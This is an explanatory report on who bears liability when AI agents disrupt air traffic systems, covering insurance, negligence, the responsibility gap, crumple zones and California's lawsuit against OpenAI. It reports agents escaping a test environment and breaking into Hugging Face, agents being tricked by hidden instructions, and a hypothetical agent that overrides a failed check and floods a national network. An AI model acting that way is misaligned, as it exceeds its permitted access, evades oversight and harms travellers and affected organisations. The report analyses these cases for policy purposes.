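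Insurance policies that cover lost business often pay only for losses after a waiting period, commonly 8 to 12 hours. The November 2026 ground stop was shorter than that, so an airline could have lost millions of dollars before its cover began, depending on whether its policy measured the waiting period against the outage itself or the disruption that followed.

Exclusions for AI are newer. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general business liability cover. Some insurers have sought much broader AI exclusions for certain policies. A clause limited to generative AI would affect a maintenance agent built on a language model but not a predictive tool such as SMART. A company might not learn which kind of exclusion its policy contains until it makes a claim. Jones Day reports that insurers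 in Europe are already raising premiums and tightening conditions because of the new product rules.

### Who is left with the loss?

After a fatal crash, families mainly struggle with how long their claims take and how hard they are to prove. The airline owes them an initial sum if the journey was international, and the manufacturer or the government may owe much more. An attacker is liable in theory, but few criminals have millions of dollars, and families can't collect from an attacker the police never identify. Families are least likely to be paid in full if they have no claim under the Montreal Convention and their case rests on a government policy choice.

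Passengers who are delayed may be unable to recover their losses. For example, a woman might be flying from Denver to Boston on the evening of 13 November 2026 to start a two-day contract worth $2,000. If the ground stop delays her arrival until Sunday, she loses the work. The Montreal Convention does not cover her domestic trip, and she gets no refund because she still travelled. The airline did not cause the ground stop, the FAA caused her no injury or property damage, and she has no contract with L3Harris. Unless she has travel insurance that covers lost earnings, she bears the whole $2,000 loss.

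Airlines are in a similar position on a larger scale. They pay for crews, hotels and empty seats, and usually have no contract with the company whose equipment failed. Airport shops and firms waiting for freight have an even weaker legal connection to anyone they could sue.

Courts have a serious reason for refusing claims like these. If everyone who lost money could sue, a small mistake such as one badly installed device might bankrupt any company willing to maintain the network, and no insurer could price the risk. Travellers can also buy their own insurance, often cheaply.

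But the rule leaves suppliers with too little reason to prevent delay. If the 1.5 million people booked to fly that evening lost an average of $150 each, their losses totaled $225 million, yet hardly any would find it worthwhile to sue. The supplier may lose its contract or pay a penalty to the FAA, but neither depends on how much passengers lost. An AI that errs while routing traffic or maintaining a network is much more likely to delay flights than to cause a crash, so most of the harm it did would be losses that suppliers have too little reason to prevent.

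A reasonable compromise would be to make whoever ran the failed system pay a fixed amount for each cancelled flight, up to a cap per incident. Insurers could price this, and passengers would not have to prove anything. It would work best when a contractor ran the system. If the FAA had to pay, the money would come from taxpayers and ticket taxes, so passengers would partly fund their own compensation.

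## Who is responsible when an AI agent acts without instructions?

If an AI agent disrupts flights without being told to, the people harmed will blame the company that built it or the company that gave it access. Philosophers disagree about whether either company deserves the blame, and courts have hardly begun to decide when either must pay compensation.

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that machines that learn can do harm for which nobody is rightly responsible. In his view, people are responsible only for what they control, meaning that they know the relevant facts and can choose what to do. The buyer of an ordinary machine can learn from its operating manual how it will behave, so control and responsibility pass together from the maker to the buyer. For example, the owner of a candle is responsible if it burns down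 a house, but the maker is responsible if it explodes.

A learning machine upsets this arrangement because neither side can predict what it will do. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The maker could not have foreseen the delay because the lift had changed its own settings since it left the factory. Matthias adds that such machines learn by trial and error, so some mistakes are unavoidable. A supervisor may be unable to prevent them if the machine has more information than a person or acts faster. Matthias thinks society is unlikely to give up such machines and must therefore find a new way to deal with the harm.

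The usual reply is that people who build and deploy a machine are still responsible for choosing to use it, even if they could not predict a particular act. Similarly, someone who lets an untrained dog loose in a playground is responsible if it bites a child, even though they could not know which child it would bite. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, saying that a maker might be responsible for selling lifts without properly advertising their dangers.

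This reply is stronger for today's AI agents than it was for the lifts of 2004, because developers have published many cases of agents working around obstacles. A contractor that gives an agent unrestricted access to an air traffic network knows what kind of trouble to expect, even though it cannot know when or where the agent will cause it.

A responsibility gap remains when an agent does harm of a kind nobody had seen before, even though its developer tested it thoroughly, a contractor limited its access and an engineer watched it closely. Blaming any of them would be unfair, but it might be fair to make one of them pay for the damage. Matthias mostly treats these two questions together, while *Learning robots and human responsibility* (Marino and Tamburrini, 2006) treats moral responsibility and liability for damage as separate problems. An airline already owes an injured passenger some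 compensation even if it did nothing wrong, and the same could apply to a company that profits from an unpredictable machine. Matthias told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling firms like Google and Apple.

### Blaming the nearest person

In practice, someone usually gets the blame, often the person closest to the failure. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares that person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology's reputation.

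One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, leaving control to pilots who were more used to monitoring the aircraft than flying it. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it, and neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing. The nose eventually rose so far that the computer rejected the readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. It sounded again each time a pilot began to correct the mistake. American news reports concentrated on the pilots, although Airbus had already begun replacing the sensors on this aircraft model and had not yet replaced the ones on flight 447.

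On 21 May 2026, seventeen years after the crash of Flight AF447, the Paris Court of Appeal convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter and held them "solely and entirely responsible", according to Arab News' *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter*. It fined each €225,000, the maximum. The conviction is not final. Airbus announced an appeal to France's highest court in *AF447 Flight* (2026) and pointed out that the judgment contradicted both the prosecutors' submissions and a 2023 acquittal.

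Elish thinks operators are most likely to become crumple zones right after a well-publicised accident. She contrasts this with the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Those accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose. Investigators had already traced the fault by then, and the press blamed the computer.

The ground stop of November 2026 fits part of this pattern. The FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, told Congress that a technician had forced an installation through, but he also mentioned a flaw in the network's design. The Straits Times reports that the FAA had been unable to interview the technician.

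Lawmakers can also create a crumple zone by requiring oversight that no human can perform. Nanda Min Htin argues in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* (Harvard Journal of Law & Technology) that the EU's AI Act and similar proposals assume a supervisor can catch an AI's mistakes. But people stop paying close attention to a machine that is nearly always right, and they cannot check a result based on patterns too subtle for them to see. If the law requires the check anyway, the supervisor is in breach as soon as the AI goes wrong, and becomes a "liability sponge" for the system's designers.

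Htin's example is a self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software had failed to recognise her, and Elish adds that the car's built-in automatic braking was off while Uber's software was driving. Uber settled with the victim's family. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, who had been streaming a television show, with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. She seems partly to blame, but Uber had given her a job that people do badly, and the company faced no criminal charge.

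An engineer who supervised a router agent could be in a worse position. If the agent proposed new settings for all 3,648 routers in the FAA's conversion programme, checking each for one minute would take about 61 hours. If the agent sent them out over ten minutes, the engineer would have about a sixth of a second to check each one. Requiring human approval of every change would then protect only the companies, which could cite the engineer's approval in their defence.

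Htin would keep a human supervisor but make the deployer liable for giving that person an impossible task. Supervisors might, for example, have to record their own judgement before seeing the AI's, and practise with a failing system. Developers would have to show that a person can oversee what they built. This seems a fairer division of responsibility, as long as a supervisor who ignores an obvious alarm still bears some of the blame.

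### Why the AI is not the defendant

A court can give judgment only against a legal person, meaning a human being or an organisation that the law allows to own property and be sued. An AI agent is neither, and it has no money to pay damages and cannot hire a lawyer. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested a legal status of "electronic person" for the most advanced robots, but experts strongly opposed the idea and it was not adopted. Critics feared companies would use it to shift their debts onto machines with no assets. Utah has since barred its public bodies from granting AI legal personhood.

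After a passenger relied on wrong advice about bereavement fares from a chatbot on Air Canada's website, the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this in 2024 and ordered Air Canada to pay about C$800. California has since passed a law, in force from January 2026, that stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI from defending a claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still argue that they were careful or that the harm was unforeseeable.

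### What a claimant has to prove

To win a negligence claim, an injured person must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused a foreseeable kind of harm. The arguments depend on the defendant's role.

| Defendant | What the claimant would argue | Likely defence |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, which built the agent | It knew the agent pushed past obstacles and sold it without adequate limits | The customer gave the agent too much access or ignored warnings |
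| Deployer, which put the agent to work | It gave the agent more access than the job needed, or did not try changes on one device first | It followed normal practice, and nobody could have predicted this act |
| Operator, who supervised the agent | The operator approved a change without looking, or ignored an alarm | Nobody could have checked the change in the time available |

The law departs most from Matthias on foreseeability. A claimant needs to show only that harm of that general kind was likely enough to guard against, not that anyone could have predicted the agent's exact act. OpenAI had told its agents to hack, although nobody had told them to leave the test environment or break into another company, as KQED points out. Harm so close to the assigned task is easier to call foreseeable than harm from a baggage-sorting agent that starts hacking.

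American courts often judge carelessness with a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. Under this formula, a defendant is negligent for skipping a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. For example, trying a new setting on one router first might cost $20,000 and remove a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $200 million failure. The expected loss from that failure is $200,000, so skipping the trial would be negligent.

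With an AI agent, nobody may know whether the chance of harm was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million. At 1 in a million, the expected loss is only $200 and the trial is not worth its price. Htin warns that when the odds are unknown, courts may conclude that someone was careless just because something went wrong. A public record of AI failures would give courts some idea of the odds and take away companies' excuse that they had never heard of the problem.

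Replacing an employee with an AI agent may also make a claim harder to win. An employer normally pays for an employee's carelessness at work, even if the company itself did nothing wrong, but that rule requires a careless person. Under standard American legal guidance, a computer program cannot be an agent in the legal sense, so a claimant would have to show that the company's own choices were at fault, such as how it selected, restricted or monitored the AI. Some scholars want courts to treat an AI's mistakes like an employee's, but it is unknown whether courts will.

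### When a criminal steps in

If a criminal takes over the agent and uses it to cause harm, the developer or deployer can argue that the crime, not its own carelessness, was the real cause. This defence usually works when the crime was hard to foresee, but it usually fails if the risk of such a crime was the reason to take care. A contractor that left its agent's password on a public website could not escape liability by blaming the intruder who used it.

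In 2003 a federal judge in New York refused to dismiss claims that victims of the September 2001 attacks had brought against airlines, security companies and Boeing. The victims accused Boeing of making cockpit doors too easy to force. The defendants argued that nobody could have foreseen hijackers flying airliners into buildings. The judge held that a crash was a foreseeable result of a hijacking, even if this kind of crash was new. By the same reasoning, a developer that knew criminals could trick its agent with hidden instructions would struggle to argue that such an attack was unforeseeable.

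### Crimes that require intent

Criminal law is hard to apply to an AI agent that acts on its own, because the main crimes against aviation require a person to have intended the act. A 1971 treaty on aviation sabotage covers people who "unlawfully and intentionally" damage navigation facilities, interfere with their operation or pass on information they know to be false, if this endangers aircraft in flight. The main American statute requires a person to act wilfully. Someone who orders an agent to jam an airport's landing system is as guilty as someone who jams it by hand. But if an agent jams the system while trying to finish a maintenance job, no one may have had the required intent.

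The cases in between are harder. A person might tell an agent to "cause trouble for this airline" and leave it unsupervised, and the agent might choose to attack a system the person had never heard of. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (Saito, Godsoe and Phan, 2026) examines a similar problem in the law of war, where civilians lose protection from attack while they directly take part in fighting. The usual test is whether the civilian's act caused harm in one step or was an integral part of a specific operation. A volunteer who uses AI to write an attack program and then launches it clearly meets this test, as does one who approves each step an agent proposes. A volunteer who sets a broad goal and leaves the rest to a team of agents fits neither part of the test, but may cause the most harm.

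Saito and colleagues suggest looking at how much the person had decided when the system was launched, but they find that existing tools for governing AI do not record this. Aviation crimes have different tests, so the argument applies to them only by analogy, but prosecutors trying to prove intent would want the same record.

Some offences require only carelessness. British law forbids anyone to endanger an aircraft recklessly or negligently, which could cover an engineer who let an untested agent change a live radar feed. If people die, prosecutors may also be able to bring manslaughter charges, as they did over flight 447 and the Überlingen collision. These offences can apply to companies as well as individuals, but they would rarely apply to a failure that only delayed flights.

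### California v. OpenAI

A California lawsuit may become the first big court test of who is responsible for the actions of autonomous agents. On 16 November 2026 the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face and other incidents. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and up to 100 parties the state may name later.

California makes two claims in its Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. One is under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing and let agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. It also alleges that, in the weeks before the attack, the company missed signs that agents had escaped from the test environment.

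The other claim is public nuisance, which in California means harm to a whole community or a considerable number of people. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the state argues that the danger to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe testing. California courts have accepted broad nuisance claims before, including against lead paint makers. But lead paint was already in thousands of homes, while much of the harm in this case is still only a risk. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* reports that the state mentions possible attacks on power grids, hospitals and emergency infrastructure.

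OpenAI allegedly told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR reports that this is more than the company had disclosed publicly. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". The figure covers losses of control that OpenAI reported, not confirmed cyberattacks.

The state wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, return money and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also wants penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted each loss of control as one violation, the two named defendants would together owe $400,000 for 80 of them, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The total could be far larger if the court counted every misleading statement to a customer. In an earlier case under the same law, Johnson & Johnson had to pay $302 million because the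 court counted its misleading marketing materials individually. None of these remedies is designed to compensate Hugging Face or anyone else whose systems the agents entered.

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that depart from its instructions, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

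American courts have long refused to treat common practice as a complete defence, so OpenAI could not rely solely on the fact that other companies have had similar incidents. In a 1932 negligence case, Learned Hand's court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because their tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast, although most other tugs had none either. OpenAI may have a better answer to the fraud claim, which depends on exactly what it promised.

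The claims in the case are still allegations, and no court is known to have ruled on them. A win for California would establish that a developer can break the law through what its agents do in testing, but it would not settle what a developer owes to a person harmed by an agent.

### Proposals for new rules

One proposal is strict liability for developers, so that victims would not have to prove carelessness. Its supporters argue that developers know most about their systems and will make them safer if they must pay for every failure. It would also close most of the financial part of Matthias's gap. Florida is already trying to impose strict liability without a new law. Its June 2026 lawsuit over ChatGPT includes claims of strict liability, negligence and public nuisance, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*, and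 seeks to make chief executive Sam Altman pay personally.

Htin objects that strict liability would discourage innovation and might stifle open-source development, since a volunteer who gives a model away cannot control or insure against what strangers do with it. He also thinks it suits products that stay the same better than AI systems that change after sale. The open-source objection is serious, but the one about change is weaker because the EU's new product rules make manufacturers responsible for updates they control. A developer may also have little influence over whether a contractor connects its agent to one test router or to the whole national network, and holding only the developer strictly liable could make the contractor less careful.

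Compulsory insurance would ensure there was money to pay victims. Insurers might also make companies safer, since a firm will adopt a safeguard that costs less than it saves in premiums. American nuclear operators already have to carry insurance and, after a major accident, contribute to a shared fund.

AI failures are difficult to insure against because they may all happen at once. An insurer with 1,000 customers, each with an independent 1% chance of a claim in any year, can expect about 10 claims a year and set its prices accordingly. If all 1,000 customers use the same model with the same flaw, the insurer may have no claims for decades and then 1,000 in a week. Insurers also have little past data, and some are already excluding AI from their policies. A compulsory insurance scheme would therefore need a cap on payments or government backing, which would leave part of the risk with victims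 or taxpayers.

Licensing would require developers or deployers to get a regulator's approval before using powerful agents, as aviation already does for pilots and aircraft. It is meant to prevent harm, which matters most when the harm would be too large for anyone to pay for. But a licence does not compensate victims, and regulators do not yet have reliable tests of whether an agent is safe. Large companies can afford the paperwork more easily than small ones, and criminals using downloaded models would not apply for a licence.

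A licence for a particular use looks more practical than one for a model. Katie Inman, an aviation lawyer who used to work at the FAA, advises companies to follow the agency's existing safety assurance procedures rather than wait for a complete set of AI rules, according to Holland & Knight's *When the Machine Decides* (2026). A company that followed those procedures would also have better evidence of reasonable care if it were sued.

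The European Commission proposed a more modest change in 2022. Its AI Liability Directive would have still required claimants to prove fault but made the rest of their case easier to prove. If a claimant showed that a company had breached a relevant duty, a court could have presumed that the breach caused the AI's harmful output, as long as that was reasonably likely. Courts could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. Unlike the new product rules, the directive would have helped companies as well as individuals bring claims. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Businesses had complained of overlapping rules, while critics of the withdrawal said claimants would now face up to 27 different national laws.

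### The November failure with an AI agent

Suppose the FAA's contractor had used an AI agent instead of its technician on 13 November 2026. A worker in Arkansas plugs in the new device for the agent to configure remotely. The agent had already failed once, in October. A hidden fault in the fibre line again stops the device from configuring itself, but this time the agent overrides the check and forces the installation through. Nobody had told it to do that or forbidden it. Messages flood the network, and flights across the country stop. The contractor licensed the agent from an AI developer and bought the device from a router maker.

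The table shows the probable outcome of claims for financial loss if nobody was hurt. The European rows cover the same failure if it happened in an EU country.

| Claimant | Against the contractor | Against the AI developer | Against the router maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger, US | Almost certainly fails | Almost certainly fails | Almost certainly fails |
| Airline, US | Fails in most states, unknown in a few | Probably fails | Probably fails |
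| FAA | Good claim, amount unknown | Unknown | Probably weak |
| Passenger, EU | Depends on the country | Depends on the country | Depends on the country |
| Airline, EU | Depends on the country | Depends on the country | Depends on the country |
| Air navigation service provider, EU | Good claim, amount unknown | Unknown | Depends on the country |

**In the United States**, a delayed passenger would have no better claim than after the real failure, because the rule against claims for purely financial loss applies whether a person or an AI made the mistake.

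An airline faces the same rule but has one helpful precedent. In 1981 a railway accident at a freight yard forced People Express Airlines to evacuate its terminal at Newark. Four years later New Jersey's highest court allowed the airline to sue the railway for lost business, because the railway could have foreseen harm to that particular business. A contractor that runs the nation's air traffic network knows that airlines depend on it. But most states have not followed New Jersey. In this case the mistake happened in Arkansas and the losses occurred across the country, so nobody can say in advance which state's law a court would apply.

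The FAA has the best claim because it has a contract. It could seek repair costs or refuse to pay for bad work, but the contract's limits on liability would affect how much it could recover. The contractor would answer that the FAA had supervised it poorly. Transportation secretary Sean Duffy admitted poor supervision in the real failure when he told senators "we should have done oversight", The Straits Times reports. The contractor would then try to recover its costs from the AI developer, whose licence probably caps what it owes.

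The FAA has no contract with the AI developer, so it would have to show that the developer owed it a duty directly. Its routers were overwhelmed but not damaged, so its loss too might count as purely financial. The developer could also argue effectively that the agent was no worse than a person, since a trained human technician did exactly the same thing in real life. That would make it harder to call the agent defective.

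The router maker would argue that its device worked as the agent had configured it. The FAA could reply that a single badly configured device should not be able to flood a national network. But a second device, in Texas, also sent a flood of messages, and nobody has fully explained why. A claimant would have to show how much of the failure came from the agent's decision and how much from the equipment or the network's design. If the contractor handed over the agent's logs, the claimant might be able to establish part of this better than by interviewing a technician.

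An injury would change these results. If two aircraft had collided while the radios were failing, the victims' families could sue all three companies. The contractor would be the easiest target, since it had warning of trouble at that site from the October failure. It is unknown whether the families could also hold the contractor liable for the agent's mistake as if an employee had made it. They might sue the developer on the claim that the agent was a defective product. American courts have not agreed on whether software counts as a product, although in 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a similar claim proceed against the makers of a chatbot.

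**In the EU**, the new product rules take effect too late to cover a failure on 13 November. They would not cover purely financial losses from a later failure either, so passengers and airlines would have to rely on national law for those. German law generally does not allow claims for carelessness that causes only financial loss, while French law does in principle, if the claimant proves fault and a direct and certain loss. Two airlines that lost the same amount in the same failure could therefore get different results in Frankfurt and Paris. The EU's passenger rules preserve an airline's right to recover its costs from whoever caused the disruption, but they do not create a claim where national law provides none.

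The European air navigation service provider would rely mainly on its contract, as the FAA would. The withdrawn directive might have helped the provider against the AI developer by letting a court presume that the developer's breach of duty led the agent to force the installation. Without the directive, the provider would have to prove this link under national law.

People injured in a later failure would have a stronger legal position than in the United States. They could claim against the AI developer and the router maker without proving carelessness, and the contractor might also count as a manufacturer if it had substantially modified the agent. They would still have to show a defect, and no court has yet decided how safe people are entitled to expect an AI agent to be, or whether an agent that overrides a failed check is defective.
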